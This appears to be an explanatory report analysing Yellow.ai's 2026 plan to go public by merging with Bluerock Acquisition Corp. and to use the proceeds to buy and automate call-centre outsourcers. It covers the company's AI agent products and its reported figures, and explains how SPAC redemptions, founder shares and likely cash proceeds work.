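# Yellow.ai's plan to list through a SPAC, buy call-centre companies and automate them

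## What has Yellow.ai announced?

Yellow.ai is a software company whose AI agents answer calls and messages from other businesses' customers. On 3 August 2026 it announced an agreement to merge with Bluerock Acquisition Corp., a company that has no operations but already has shares trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The merger would make Yellow.ai a listed company and give it more than $200 million in cash, provided that Bluerock's shareholders don't withdraw their money. Yellow.ai plans to use part of that cash to buy call-centre companies. It wants to rebuild these businesses, which today employ people to answer the phone, around its software.

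### Outsourcers, agents, SPACs and roll-ups

An outsourcer, or business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, runs customer service or office work for other companies under contract. For example, when a customer calls a retailer about a broken kettle, the person who answers in the retailer's name, finds the order in its system and sends a new kettle may well work for an outsourcer, possibly in another country. The retailer pays the outsourcer for the hours worked or the calls taken. In *Yellow.ai, a Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public* (2026), the press release on the merger, Yellow.ai also counts technical support, finance and accounting, and human resources as outsourcers' work.

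An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It can answer questions, and it can also plan a task and carry it out in a company's systems. Where an older chatbot would have told the kettle's owner the returns policy, an agent should be able to find the order, check that the kettle is still under guarantee, book the replacement and confirm the delivery date.

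A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell company that sells shares to the public, puts the cash in a trust account, and then looks for a private company to merge with. Through the merger, the private company becomes listed and receives whatever cash the SPAC's shareholders don't take back. SPACs are also called blank-cheque companies, a name that fits Bluerock Acquisition Corp. (2025), which told its first investors that it might merge with a business in any industry.

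In a roll-up, a buyer acquires several similar companies to run them as one. Private-equity firms, which buy whole companies with their investors' money, have done this with dental practices, vets and many other businesses. The buyer usually hopes to save on shared costs such as offices, accounting and purchasing. Yellow.ai also hopes to save on labour by automating call-centre work.

### The agreement

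The merged company will be called Yellow.ai and trade under the ticker YAI on the Nasdaq Capital Market, the tier of the exchange with the lightest entry requirements. The two companies put its pro forma equity value at about $550 million. That is the value of all its shares at the deal price, assuming no Bluerock shareholder asks for a refund. It includes the cash the merger would bring in, so it is much higher than the price the deal puts on Yellow.ai alone.

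The deal is expected to raise more than $200 million, according to The Next Web's *Yellow.ai is going public to buy the call centres*. That total combines the $172.5 million Bluerock placed in trust when it listed with $30 million that institutional investors have committed through a PIPE, a sale of shares to chosen buyers alongside the merger. Yellow.ai's founders and senior managers are also putting their own money into the PIPE, but the company didn't say how much when it described the sale.

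Both boards had approved the merger by the time of the announcement. Bluerock's shareholders had not yet voted on it, and the companies expected to complete it in the second half of 2026.

### What the money is for

Yellow.ai plans to spend the proceeds on its software platform, on sales, and on buying outsourcers to rebuild on that platform. The Next Web reported these uses but not how the money would be divided among them, and it named no company that Yellow.ai had agreed to buy. Going by that report, Bluerock's shareholders in August could judge only the kind of company Yellow.ai wanted to buy, not a specific acquisition.

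The same article says Yellow.ai will spend "much of the money" on acquisitions. In *Yellow.ai, a Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, the company lists its routes to growth as "organic growth, BPO roll-ups, and proprietary industry-specific AI models" but gives no amount for any of them, so "much" looks like the reporter's inference.

Yellow.ai may well spend most of the $200 million on acquisitions. The sum is about six times the $34 million or so of revenue that it booked last year, and a software company of that size would struggle to spend it all quickly on engineers and salespeople. Buying outsourcers could use up far more, because their owners will want to be paid for the contracts, staff and revenue that come with them. Still, the August wording would also fit a company that spent only a tenth of the money, on one small call centre, as well as one that spent nearly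 all of it on five.

Most AI companies in this field sell software to outsourcers rather than buying them. Part of the reason to buy one is the larger share of the client's money. A software supplier earns a licence fee, while the owner of the call centre collects everything the client pays for the service, but has to cover the payroll from it.

Yellow.ai also bases its case on the size of the outsourcing market, which it puts at $384 billion today. It cites a projection that the market will reach $906 billion by 2035, with the AI-agent portion growing from $12 billion to $295 billion, or about 43% a year. The company says people still answer roughly 85% of customer-service calls, and its managers believe the move from human to AI service will be one of the largest shifts in corporate spending in the coming decade.

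The $384 billion includes bookkeeping and personnel administration as well as phone calls, but the 85% applies only to calls, so multiplying the two would not give the size of the human call-centre market.

The projection is also slightly at odds with Yellow.ai's account of AI replacing call-centre work. Excluding AI agents, the rest of the trade still grows from $372 billion to $611 billion, or nearly 6% a year. (This assumes that the AI figure is part of the larger one, as the company's word "sub-segment" implies.) If the projection is right, outsourcers that change very little will do reasonably well over the decade, and their owners have no pressing reason to sell cheaply to Yellow.ai. If AI instead shrinks the rest of the trade, sellers should be easier to find, but the existing revenue of the businesses they are selling will be in danger.

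### Who would run it

Raghu Ravinutala, Rashid Khan and Jaya Kishore Reddy founded Yellow.ai in 2016 and still lead its product and platform. They have added two partners for the new strategy. Kaushik Bhaskar has experience running outsourcing operations, and Nand Sharma has experience with private-equity roll-ups. The company says the five partners together have "the three capabilities a consolidation strategy requires", meaning technology, running outsourcing operations, and buying and combining companies.

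Those last two would have to come from Yellow.ai's side, because Bluerock's public profile shows no call-centre experience. The SPAC's backer is an asset manager, also called Bluerock, whose principals come from real estate and capital markets. Ramin Kamfar is the asset manager's founder and chief executive.

Yellow.ai's investor page, *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, lists job titles that give some idea of how the company plans to organise itself. Ravinutala is chief executive, Reddy is chief product officer, and Khan runs marketing and investor relations. Bhaskar is chief executive of a unit named AI Services. Sharma is president and group chief financial officer, while Vel Kaniappan is chief financial officer of the "Yellow.ai Platform".

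A software company with $34 million of revenue does not normally need two finance chiefs. The arrangement makes more sense for a group with a software arm and a services arm, in which Bhaskar would presumably run the outsourcers and Sharma would find them and finance their purchase. This interpretation is based on job titles and could be wrong in the details, but it suggests that Yellow.ai is serious about the acquisitions, since it has filled the senior posts before it has any outsourcers to manage.

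### From shell company to registration statement

Bluerock went from formation to a merger agreement in under thirteen months:

- 11 July 2025: Bluerock comes into existence as a shell, the starting date of the accounts in Bluerock Acquisition Corp.'s *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended September 30, 2025* (2026), a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- 10 to 12 December 2025: The SEC clears Bluerock's share sale on the 10th, trading starts on the 11th, and the sale closes on the 12th. Investors buy 17.25 million units at $10 each. A unit consists of one share and a third of a warrant, and a whole warrant gives its holder the right to buy another share at $11.50.
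- 24 July 2026: Bluerock's backers file to raise $150 million for a second SPAC, this one aimed at Web3 (internet services built on blockchains). In its note on that filing, Renaissance Capital (2026), a research firm that follows new listings, still describes the first SPAC as looking for companies with strong growth prospects.
- 3 August 2026: Yellow.ai and Bluerock announce their agreement. It is the only new SPAC merger in three days, by the count in Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC IPO Update* (2026).
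- 4 December 2026: The two companies announce the public filing of their registration statement, in *Yellow.ai and Bluerock Acquisition Corp. Advance Proposed Business Combination* (2026).

The registration statement, on the SEC's Form S-4, is both the prospectus for the shares that the merged company will issue and the proxy statement with which Bluerock asks its shareholders for their votes. It must set out the merger terms, the accounts of both companies and the risks. Companies are liable for errors in an S-4 under stricter rules than apply to a press release, so it is a better place than the August publicity to look for a split of the proceeds or an acquisition already under negotiation.

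Once the registration statement is filed, the SEC's staff review it and normally send questions, which the companies answer in amended versions until the SEC declares the statement effective. Bluerock then sends the final version to its shareholders and holds the vote. Shareholders who want their cash back have to ask for it around the same time. The merger can close and YAI can start trading only if the vote passes and the other conditions of the agreement are met.

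The timetable from August therefore looks very tight. The second half of 2026 ends on 31 December, 27 days after the announcement of the filing. SEC rules in force since 2024 generally require a SPAC to send shareholders the proxy statement at least 20 days before they vote on a merger of this kind. For a vote on 31 December, the SEC would have to finish its review by about 11 December, a week after the announcement. That is just possible, because companies can submit a draft for confidential review before they file publicly. If Yellow.ai and Bluerock did so, the SEC's staff may already have asked most of their questions. But a first public filing in December much more often leads to a vote in the new year, so early 2027 now looks like the realistic date, whether or not the companies have formally changed the timetable.

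## What does Yellow.ai sell, and how big is its business?

Yellow.ai sells a software platform that companies use to build and run AI agents for phone calls, chat, email and social media. The agents can serve a client's customers or employees. Yellow.ai has about $34 million in revenue, while the largest outsourcers, such as Teleperformance and Concentrix, each take in around $10 billion a year.

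### One call, step by step

Suppose the owner of the broken kettle rings the retailer at nine in the evening, and a Yellow.ai agent takes the call.

In most voice agents, a speech-recognition program transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. (Some newer models process the audio directly.) Each stage takes time, and callers tend to start talking again after more than a second or so of silence. This is why Yellow.ai advertises its voice agents' short delay, and it also advertises that they cover 135 or more languages.

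Next, the platform picks a language model. Yellow.ai can draw on more than 15, including its own and some from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its investor overview, *Yellow.ai Powers AI Agents That Think, Act, and Resolve*. A small, cheap model can answer a question about opening hours, but a dispute over whether limescale voids the guarantee probably needs a stronger, slower one. Yellow.ai therefore doesn't depend on a single supplier, but its rivals can buy most of the same models.

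A language model can't reliably state this retailer's guarantee terms on its own, so the platform has to find them in the client's documents and pass them to the model with the transcript. The platform also keeps a record of the conversation across channels, so if the caller had sent a photo of the kettle by chat that afternoon, the voice agent should be able to carry on from there.

To do something about the kettle, the agent then needs access to the retailer's order system. Yellow.ai supplies ready-made connections to common business software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. It puts the number at more than 150 on its home page, *Smarter Interactions with AI Agents That Think, Act, and Resolve*, and at more than 100 in the August press release. For older systems, it offers a translator program that runs on the client's premises, described in *Yellow.ai Named a Strong Performer in the Forrester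 Wave™*. An outsourcer would often need this program because its staff work in whatever systems its clients have.

If the agent can't resolve the matter, or the caller asks for a person, the platform transfers the call to a human. In call centres that use Genesys, a widely used program for distributing calls among staff, it can send both text and voice queries to human agents, according to *Yellow.ai + Genesys Integration*. If no staff are available, as may happen at nine in the evening, the agent can only arrange a call back.

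Finally, the platform logs the call. Yellow.ai promises full audit trails, which should let the retailer check what the agent told the caller and what it did in the order system.

### Nexus, Nexus Vox and Nexus EDGE

Yellow.ai uses the name Nexus for most of what it sells. Nexus itself is a tool that builds agents from descriptions the client's staff give in ordinary language. In *Introducing NEXUS*, the company promises that the tool will also connect each new agent to the client's systems, test it on thousands of simulated users, and repair faults within limits the client sets. Nexus can also analyse past conversations, for instance to find out why agents solved fewer problems this month than last. It could save clients a lot of work, because on older chatbot platforms staff had to draw each conversation as a flow chart and list by hand every request the bot should recognise.

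Clients don't seem to have used it much yet. Yellow.ai says that more than 700 agents use the feature, that it has completed more than 6,000 multi-step actions, and that people have created 77 agents through it. That is about one new agent for every eight clients. The figures are undated and may come from the first weeks after the launch, but they were still on Yellow.ai's site after it announced the merger.

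Yellow.ai also gives Nexus a success rate of 98.9, presumably a percentage, for "every tool call", meaning each time it uses another program. Errors add up over a long task. If a task takes ten such steps and each works 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work about 90% of the time. Even then, we would know only that the steps ran without error, and the agent could still have ordered the wrong product.

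Nexus Vox is the voice product that took the kettle call. Yellow.ai says it is the company's fastest-growing and most widely adopted product, but does not give its revenue.

Yellow.ai launched Nexus EDGE at the end of September 2026 for its clients' employees. It runs on each employee's computer and fixes IT, human-resources and operations problems there, according to the company's release, *Yellow.ai Launches Nexus EDGE, the Agentic Desktop Interface* (2026). It can do only what the employee already has permission to do. For example, someone whose laptop won't connect to the office network might get it working without calling the IT help desk. Outsourcers run many of those help desks, so EDGE could be useful in the businesses Yellow.ai wants to buy.

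### From chatbots to language models

The company started in India in 2016 as Yellow Messenger and made chatbots for messaging services, though one of its own blog posts, *Yellow.ai Raises $20 Million Series B Round To Fuel Global Expansion* (2020), gives the founding year as 2015. It went through start-up programmes at Microsoft and SAP and raised an undisclosed sum in 2016. It then raised $4 million from Lightspeed Venture Partners and individual investors (Inc42, *Lightspeed, Angel Investors Bet $4 Mn On Conversational AI Yellow Messenger*). Lightspeed led a $20 million round in 2020.

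Yellow.ai's big funding round, in August 2021, raised $78.15 million. WestBridge Capital, an Indian investment firm, led it, and Sapphire Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and Lightspeed also invested. By then the company had changed its name and moved its headquarters to the United States, according to *Enterprise Conversational AI Startup Yellow.ai Raises $78.15M* (2021).

Its chatbots in those years relied on recognising intents, which are types of request such as "return an item" or "change my address". The software matched each customer's message to an intent and then followed the steps the client had set for it. Yellow.ai claims in *Accelerate your automation journey with DynamicNLP* that this technology is over 97% accurate. That figure covers only recognising the request, which is the first step in handling it. Language models have since taken over much of the work, because they can handle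 requests that nobody listed in advance and can choose the next step themselves.

The three rounds with known amounts add up to $102.15 million, the same total Yellow.ai gave in its release *yellow.ai Raises $78.15M to Deliver Total Customer Experience Automation* (2021). The investor overview now gives $103 million, so the company appears to have raised almost no new money from investors in five years, while other AI companies raised enormous sums. Yellow.ai may have been thrifty. If it had used up the whole 2021 round, it would have spent only about $16 million a year more than it took in, leaving aside any loans and the cash it already had. It's also possible that investors weren't offering terms the founders liked.

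Yellow.ai's valuation in its 2021 funding round is not public. Dealroom's *Yellow.ai*, an entry in a database of start-ups, gives an estimate of €284 million to €426 million for August of that year. This range is almost exactly four to six times the amount raised in the round, at the exchange rate implied by Dealroom's other figures for the company. The estimate therefore seems to come from a rule of thumb about how much of a company investors usually buy in such a round, and it shouldn't count as evidence of the price WestBridge paid.

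Early and late investors may get very different returns from the merger. VCCircle's *How are WestBridge, Titan Capital placed as AI firm inks SPAC deal* (2026) describes WestBridge and Titan Capital as facing "divergent" outcomes. Titan usually invests in very young companies, so I guess that it will get a good return and WestBridge a poor one.

### What the revenue figure leaves out

The $34 million figure was unaudited when Yellow.ai announced it in August, and the company did not report a profit or loss with it. The audited accounts in the registration statement should settle several points that matter to anyone buying the shares.

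The August announcement doesn't show whether Yellow.ai's recurring revenue, the part that comes in every year under contract, has grown since 2021. This matters to investors because a company that had risen to $34 million from $20 million would be a very different investment from one that had fallen from $40 million. My Startup World's *Yellow.ai raises $78.15M in Series C funding* reports the company's 2021 claim that recurring revenue had grown by 470% since its previous round, but Yellow.ai didn't give the starting amount. The August announcement mentions a deliberate move towards larger contracts and says "enterprise accounts" now provide over 70% of recurring revenue, but that figure only describes the mix of clients.

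The accounts should also show whether Yellow.ai is losing money, how much, and how much cash it has left. If auditors doubt that a company can pay its bills for the next year, they have to add a warning about its ability to continue as a "going concern". Such a warning would mean that Yellow.ai needs the money from the merger to survive as well as to buy call centres.

Yellow.ai's gross margin is the best public clue to what its automated calls cost to run. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, which for Yellow.ai include fees to model suppliers, telephone charges and computing. It matters more than usual here because the plan to automate call centres depends on an automated call costing much less than one handled by a person.

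Finally, a few clients may bring in a large part of the revenue. Losing one would badly hurt a company of this size.

### What counts as a conversation?

Yellow.ai says it handles 16 billion conversations a year for more than 650 enterprise clients. Its revenue of $34 million works out to about 0.2 cents per conversation. A minute on the phone typically costs more than that in telephone charges alone, so very few of these conversations can be phone calls.

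The same total works out at about 25 million conversations per client per year, or 67,000 a day. A big bank or mobile operator might have that many, but it's hard to believe that 650 clients do on average when the average client pays Yellow.ai only about $52,000 a year, roughly what it costs to employ one call-centre worker in the United States.

The count makes more sense if it includes messages that companies send out, such as delivery notices, payment reminders and special offers. Yellow.ai sells software for this. It advertises outbound as well as inbound contacts on its Genesys page and pitches WhatsApp as a sales channel in *Yellow.ai + WhatsApp Business*. *Yellow.ai Raises $78M Series C Financing*, a note by Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented it in 2021, refers to billions of "sales, marketing, and employee engagement conversations" each month. Yellow.ai may also count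 every message in an exchange separately.

In 2020 Yellow.ai had 125 enterprise customers and 30 million conversations a month, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Conversational AI Startup Raises $20M Series B Led By Lightspeed Venture Partners*.

| Year | Enterprise clients | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 125 | 30 million |
| 2021 | more than 700 | "billions" |
| 2026 | more than 650 | about 1.3 billion |

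Between 2020 and 2021 the number of clients rose nearly sixfold, and so did recurring revenue if the 470% is right. Conversations rose more than thirtyfold. Perhaps clients suddenly began to use the software far more heavily, but it seems likelier that the company started counting more things as conversations. (The "billions" may also be loose wording by the lawyers. Taken literally, it would put the 2021 volume above today's.)

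If only 1% of the 16 billion interactions were real exchanges with customers who wanted something, and these brought in all the revenue, Yellow.ai would earn about 21 cents for each. That is a believable price for automated service. Intercom, a rival, has charged 99 cents for each problem its agent solves. But Yellow.ai would then handle only 160 million customer requests a year, making it a much smaller company than the 16 billion figure suggests. That would also weaken its claim to investors that every interaction improves its platform and gives it a "compounding data advantage", because an agent won't learn much about solving customers' problems from a delivery notice that nobody answers.

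The number of clients is uncertain too. Yellow.ai says on its home page that more than 1,300 global brands trust it, twice the 650 in the merger announcement. Both figures could be true, since one client may own several brands, and the larger number may include small or former customers. With 1,300 paying clients, average revenue per client would fall to about $26,000 a year. On either reading of the 2026 figures, Yellow.ai has no more *enterprise* clients than the 700 it claimed five years ago, so any growth in revenue from them since then must have come from selling more to each.

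### What three customers report

Yellow.ai publishes results from named customers in its investor overview. The company chose these cases, so they are better evidence of what its software can do in favourable conditions than of what a typical client gets.

Waste Connections, a North American rubbish-collection company, uses a Yellow.ai voice agent to answer calls after hours. Its director of operations applications, Doug Mooneyham, says automating routine queries has saved millions of dollars over the past year, but he doesn't explain the calculation. The savings would be much smaller if the company would otherwise have left night-time calls unanswered instead of paying people to take them. Next to his comment, Yellow.ai gives a "volume" of more than 15 million and more than 100,000 unique customers. That works out to around 150 contacts per customer, which is implausibly high for calls about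 rubbish collection, so the 15 million probably refers to something smaller than calls.

The most striking figures are from Ferrellgas, an American propane supplier. According to Yellow.ai, Ferrellgas has halved its "human agent headcount", and its AI agents handle three times as many payments as before. But Yellow.ai doesn't give the size of the team, the period covered, or what happened to the people who left. Propane companies get far more calls in winter than in summer, so the choice of months to compare could make a big difference. Joanne Reusch, Ferrellgas's director of service quality, doesn't mention job cuts in her comment. She calls the voice product a great tool for the company's service staff and "a new thing to watch for", which suggests she was speaking near the start of the project.

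VIPdesk is the most relevant of the three to the merger because it is an outsourcer. It launched a Yellow.ai chat agent in six weeks, and its chief AI officer, Jeff Kramp, says the agent now automates more than 70% of customer interactions. Yellow.ai prints 80% beside his comment. Either figure would be impressive for chat, but neither covers phone calls. It is also unclear whether "automates" refers to the resolution rate (the share of contacts in which the software solves the problem without a person) or to containment (the share that never reach a person, including customers who gave up). The 92% customer satisfaction that Yellow.ai reports for VIPdesk doesn't show which is meant, since customers who give up often don't fill in the survey.

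Elsewhere on its site, Yellow.ai offers to automate "up to 80%" of queries and claims a 60% cut in operating costs, but it names no client that achieved that cut. Independent tests and results at other companies, covered later in this report, are better evidence of how much call-centre work can be automated.

### Ratings and rivals

Forrester and Gartner, two research firms that advise companies on buying software, have rated the platform. In the second quarter of 2026, Forrester assessed 14 conversational AI platforms for customer service and named Yellow.ai a Strong Performer, the second of its four grades. It recommended the product to companies that want quick results and want employees to be able to build their own applications without coding. Gartner called Yellow.ai a Challenger in 2025, as it had in 2023. Gartner's Challengers sell and deliver well but have a less convincing vision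 of where the market is going than its Leaders do.

These are respectable ratings in a crowded field, but neither firm put Yellow.ai in its top group. The merger announcement nonetheless calls it a "global leader". Both firms rated Yellow.ai's software, not its ability to run a call centre.

Yellow.ai has three kinds of competitor. Start-ups such as Sierra, Decagon, Parloa and PolyAI also sell agents for customer service. Kore.ai and Cognigy, like Yellow.ai, began with an earlier generation of chatbots. The third kind is the big suppliers of customer-service software, including Salesforce, Genesys, Zendesk and NICE, which bought Cognigy in 2025. Competing with these suppliers is awkward because Yellow.ai's agents have to work inside their products. A retailer that already keeps its customer records in Salesforce can also buy an agent from Salesforce, whose investment arm owns a stake in Yellow.ai.

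Several of these companies are much larger. Sierra announced in November 2025 that it had reached $100 million of annual recurring revenue, less than two years after its launch. This revenue is about three times what Yellow.ai earns after ten years. Yellow.ai is also smaller than Exotel, an Indian company that sells phone services and AI software for customer contact. For its 2025 fiscal year, Exotel reported revenue of ₹490.5 crore (about $58 million) and earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) of about $4 million.

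Yellow.ai would find it hard to outspend companies like Salesforce and Sierra on engineers or salespeople, even with $200 million from the merger. If it owned call centres, it could use its AI agents there without first beating those companies to a sale, as long as the call centres' clients agreed.

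## How does the merger work, and how much cash will it bring?

The merger could bring Yellow.ai between about $30 million and a little over $200 million before fees. The lower figure is the PIPE alone. The higher one would require every public shareholder in Bluerock to leave their money in, but at recent prices most would do better to take it out. My best guess is less than $50 million.

### What Bluerock's investors own

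Bluerock's trust account can hold only cash and short-term US government debt, directly or through money-market funds. By 31 March 2026 interest had raised the balance from $172.5 million to $174.2 million, or $10.10 for each of the 17.25 million public shares, according to Bluerock Acquisition Corp.'s *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter.

The trust balance has grown since. Weiss Ratings' *Bluerock Acquisition Corp. BLRK*, a page of quarterly figures, lists non-cash items of $1.58 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $1.42 million for the third. These are almost certainly interest on the trust, because the first-quarter entry matches the interest reported in Bluerock's own accounts. Adding them to the earlier balance gives about $177.2 million at the end of September, or $10.27 a share.

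An investor who paid $3,000 for 300 units in December 2025 got 300 shares and 100 warrants. When Bluerock holds its vote on the Yellow.ai merger, she can hand back the shares for her part of the trust, about $3,080 at the September value. She can do this whether she votes for the merger, against it or not at all.

She also keeps the warrants. From 30 days after the merger until five years after it, they let her buy 100 shares in the merged company at $11.50 each. If Yellow.ai does very well, she can still profit from it, and if Yellow.ai goes bankrupt she has lost nothing. (Yellow.ai can cut the five years short once its shares have closed at $18 or more on 20 days out of 30. It can then buy back the warrants for a cent each, so holders have to use them or lose them.)

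A shareholder, or a group acting together, needs Bluerock's consent to redeem more than 15% of the public shares. This hardly limits total redemptions, because seven large holders acting separately could still empty the trust.

Bluerock has until 12 December 2027, 24 months after the sale closed, to complete a merger. If it fails, it must return the money in the trust to the public shareholders. It can ask them for more time, but it must then also offer them their money back. This deadline doesn't yet threaten Yellow.ai's deal, though merger agreements usually set an earlier one.

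### What Bluerock's backers stand to gain

A SPAC's sponsor, the firm that sets it up, receives founder shares as its reward. Bluerock's sponsor paid $25,000 for them. It holds 5.69 million of the 5.75 million now outstanding, and two independent directors hold the rest. The sponsor also spent $3 million on warrants like those in the units.

At $10 a share, the sponsor's founder shares would be worth $56.9 million. If Bluerock doesn't complete a merger, those shares get nothing from the trust, and the sponsor's warrants expire worthless. A valuation firm valued the founder shares at only $3.12 each in October 2025, presumably because of this risk.

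The sponsor therefore does much better with a bad merger than with none. Even if Yellow.ai's shares fell to $1, the founder shares would still be worth $5.7 million, nearly twice what the sponsor paid for those shares and its warrants together. But it has to hold the shares for 180 days after the merger, or until the price has reached $12 on 20 trading days out of 30, if that comes sooner.

Cantor Fitzgerald, the bank that led Bluerock's share sale, is in a similar position. It bought $1.5 million of warrants, and the underwriters will collect a $7.35 million deferred fee only if a merger closes.

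### Why the vote is the easy part

To approve the merger, Bluerock needs a majority of the shares voted, and the sponsor has promised to vote its founder shares in favour. If all shareholders vote, the merger also needs the support of about a third of the public shares. If only half the public shares are voted, it needs about 1.4 million of them, or 8% of all public shares.

Shareholders who plan to redeem also have a reason to vote yes, since their warrants are worthless without a merger. In August 2026, for example, shareholders of the SPAC Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp. II approved its merger with Pasqal, a French quantum-computing company, with 89% of the votes cast. Yet holders of 90.6% of the public shares took their cash back, according to secwatch.observer's *Shareholders approve Pasqal business combination; ~26M shares redeemed* (2026), an automated summary of the SPAC's filing.

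So a large majority for Yellow.ai would tell us very little about how much money it was going to get.

### Rebuilding the $550 million

The Next Web gives Yellow.ai's pre-money valuation as roughly $300 million. At $10 a share, that makes 30 million shares for its current owners. The rest of the count follows from Bluerock's filings and the size of the PIPE:

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Value at $10 ($ millions) |
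|---|---|---|
| Yellow.ai's current owners | 30.00 | 300.0 |
| Bluerock's public shareholders | 17.25 | 172.5 |
| Holders of founder shares | 5.75 | 57.5 |
| PIPE investors | 3.00 | 30.0 |
| Total | 56.00 | 560.0 |

This total exceeds the companies' own figure of about $550 million by $10 million, or one million shares. The most likely reason is rounding, because a pre-money valuation of $290 million would close the gap exactly. The sponsor may also have agreed to give up some founder shares, which is common when a target company bargains hard. The exact share count should be in the registration statement.

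An earn-out or warrants could increase the share count later. SPAC mergers often include an earn-out, which gives the target's owners extra shares if the price reaches a set level, and headline values usually leave these shares out. Bluerock also has 10.25 million warrants outstanding. If holders exercised them all for cash, Yellow.ai would receive another $118 million, but they will do so only if the shares are above $11.50. At $18, they would pay $118 million for shares worth $185 million, at the other shareholders' expense.

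Holders of the founder shares could also receive up to 750,000 more shares as a result of the PIPE, because Bluerock's rules increase the number of founder shares when it issues new shares for a merger. The holders can waive this right, and it lapses if the public redeems three million shares or more.

### What redemptions would do to the cash

*Yellow.ai, a Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public* assumes no redemptions. The next table allows for them, using the share count above, the trust balance on 31 March and a PIPE of $30 million at $10 a share. Interest since March would add about $3 million to the first row and almost nothing to the third.

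| Public shares redeemed | Trust cash plus PIPE | After the $7.35M deferred fee | Yellow.ai's current owners | Public | Founder shares | PIPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $204.2M | $196.9M | 54% | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | $117.1M | $109.8M | 63% | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| 90% | $47.4M | $40.1M | 74% | 4% | 14% | 7% |
| 100% | $30.0M | $22.7M | 77% | 0% | 15% | 8% |

If holders redeem 90% of the shares, the trust supplies only about $17 million and the PIPE becomes the larger source of cash. The founder shares and the underwriters' fee don't shrink with redemptions unless someone renegotiates them, so each remaining investor bears more of both.

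Other bills will reduce the cash further. Bluerock lost $471,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Weiss Ratings, even though the trust earned about $1.4 million and ordinary running costs were only $163,000. Some other expense of about $1.7 million must account for the difference. It was probably lawyers' and advisers' work on the merger, and Bluerock had paid almost none of it by the end of September. Without new loans, Bluerock would have had only about $160,000 left outside the trust, too little to cover it. Yellow.ai must also pay its own lawyers, auditors and bankers, whose fees in a merger of this kind normally run to several million dollars. With 90% redemptions, a fair guess is that $35 million or less would be left to spend.

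Some companies protect themselves with a minimum-cash condition, which lets them cancel the merger if too little money remains. Ursa Major, an American maker of rocket engines, set a minimum of $150 million from the trust and PIPE combined in its merger with another Bleichroeder SPAC (secwatch.observer's *Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp III to merge with Ursa Major Technologies* (2026)). If Yellow.ai had the same condition, it could cancel if redemptions exceeded about 31%.

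Any such clause would be in the merger agreement. But even a strict one wouldn't guarantee the money, because the company it protects can normally waive it. A company that has spent months on a merger and needs cash may well accept $47 million rather than nothing.

### Why most shareholders will probably redeem

Weiss Ratings' page *Bluerock Acquisition Corp* lists Bluerock's shares at $10.07. The price is undated, but the latest accounts on the page are for June 2026, when the trust held about $10.19 a share. By September the trust's value per share was 20 cents above the $10.07 price.

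Investors pay a little less than the trust value today because they have to wait for the trust's money. A discount like this doesn't mean they dislike Yellow.ai in particular, but it does mean they put almost no value on the chance to own it. If they expected the merged company's shares to trade at $12, they would pay more than the trust value now.

Someone who bought at $10.07 and redeemed at $10.27 would make 2% in a few months with hardly any risk. Many hedge funds hold SPAC shares for this purpose. Simply Wall St's *Bluerock Acquisition Ownership* shows institutions holding 13.5 million Bluerock shares, 78% of the public ones. The site doesn't separate funds that want to own an AI company from funds that want the interest, but in most SPACs the second group is much larger.

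Investors had sold only 1,135 Bluerock shares short in mid-October (Wilder, 2026, *Bluerock Acquisition Corp. (NASDAQ:BLRK) Shares Shorted*). There is little to gain by betting against the shares, because the trust keeps their price from falling far before the redemption deadline. The low number of short sales therefore isn't a sign of confidence in Yellow.ai.

Yellow.ai would have to be worth more than $300 million for a shareholder to do better by staying in than by redeeming. Suppose it is worth exactly $300 million, and holders of 90% of the public shares redeem. The merged company would then have a $300 million business and about $40 million in cash, spread over 40.5 million shares, or $8.40 a share, compared with $10.27 from the trust. With no redemptions, the figure would still be only about $8.90, because of the founder shares and the underwriters' fee.

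For a share to be worth $10.27, Yellow.ai's business has to be worth about $375 million, a quarter more than the deal price. This holds however many other shareholders redeem, because each of them takes out $10.27 for a share that would be worth $10.27. This calculation leaves out the other merger costs and the warrants, so the business would actually have to be worth more. Even an investor optimistic enough about AI call centres to value Yellow.ai at $375 million or far more could redeem, then buy the shares after the merger if the price has dropped.

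Bluerock and Yellow.ai can try to limit redemptions, for example by giving some of the founder shares to investors who promise not to redeem. Good news before the deadline, such as a strong quarter or a signed acquisition on attractive terms, would also help if it lifted the share price above the trust value.

### How other SPAC mergers have turned out

The best-known study, *A Sober Look at SPACs* (Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan, 2022), examined 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020. In the median merger, investors redeemed 73% of the public shares. The median SPAC had sold its shares for $10 each but brought less than $7 in cash per outstanding share to the merger. Share prices usually fell afterwards, and they tended to fall most where the SPAC had brought the least cash per share.

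A similar calculation for Bluerock divides its cash after the underwriters' fee by all the shares that don't go to Yellow.ai's current owners. The result is about $7.60 a share with no redemptions, $6.30 with 50% redemptions and $3.80 with 90%. By the study's standards, Bluerock is therefore an ordinary SPAC if shareholders redeem half their shares, and a bad one if they redeem nearly all of them.

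The 47 mergers took place just before the boom of late 2020 and early 2021, when redemptions were temporarily much lower. After the boom, rates above 90% became common. Pasqal's 90.6% redemption rate shows that a company in a fashionable field can still lose nearly the whole trust in 2026, though one merger can't establish this year's average.

Boardroom Alpha listed the largest price moves among SPACs on 3 August, the day Yellow.ai announced its deal. Eight of the listed SPACs had announced mergers, and four of those eight traded below $10, one at $5.08. The deadline for redeeming that one had presumably passed, since nobody would sell a share for $5.08 if they could still redeem it for $10 or more. The list picks out extreme cases, but it gives some idea of how far a price can fall once shareholders can no longer redeem their shares for cash from the trust.

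Some SPAC mergers never close. On 19 November 2025, Blockfusion, a data-centre company, signed a merger agreement with Blue Acquisition Corp., a different SPAC from Bluerock. The two companies amended the agreement six times, and Blockfusion ended it on 1 December 2026, a day after the final deadline, because the conditions for closing were still unmet, according to secwatch.observer's *Blockfusion terminates SPAC merger with Blue Acquisition Corp* (2026).

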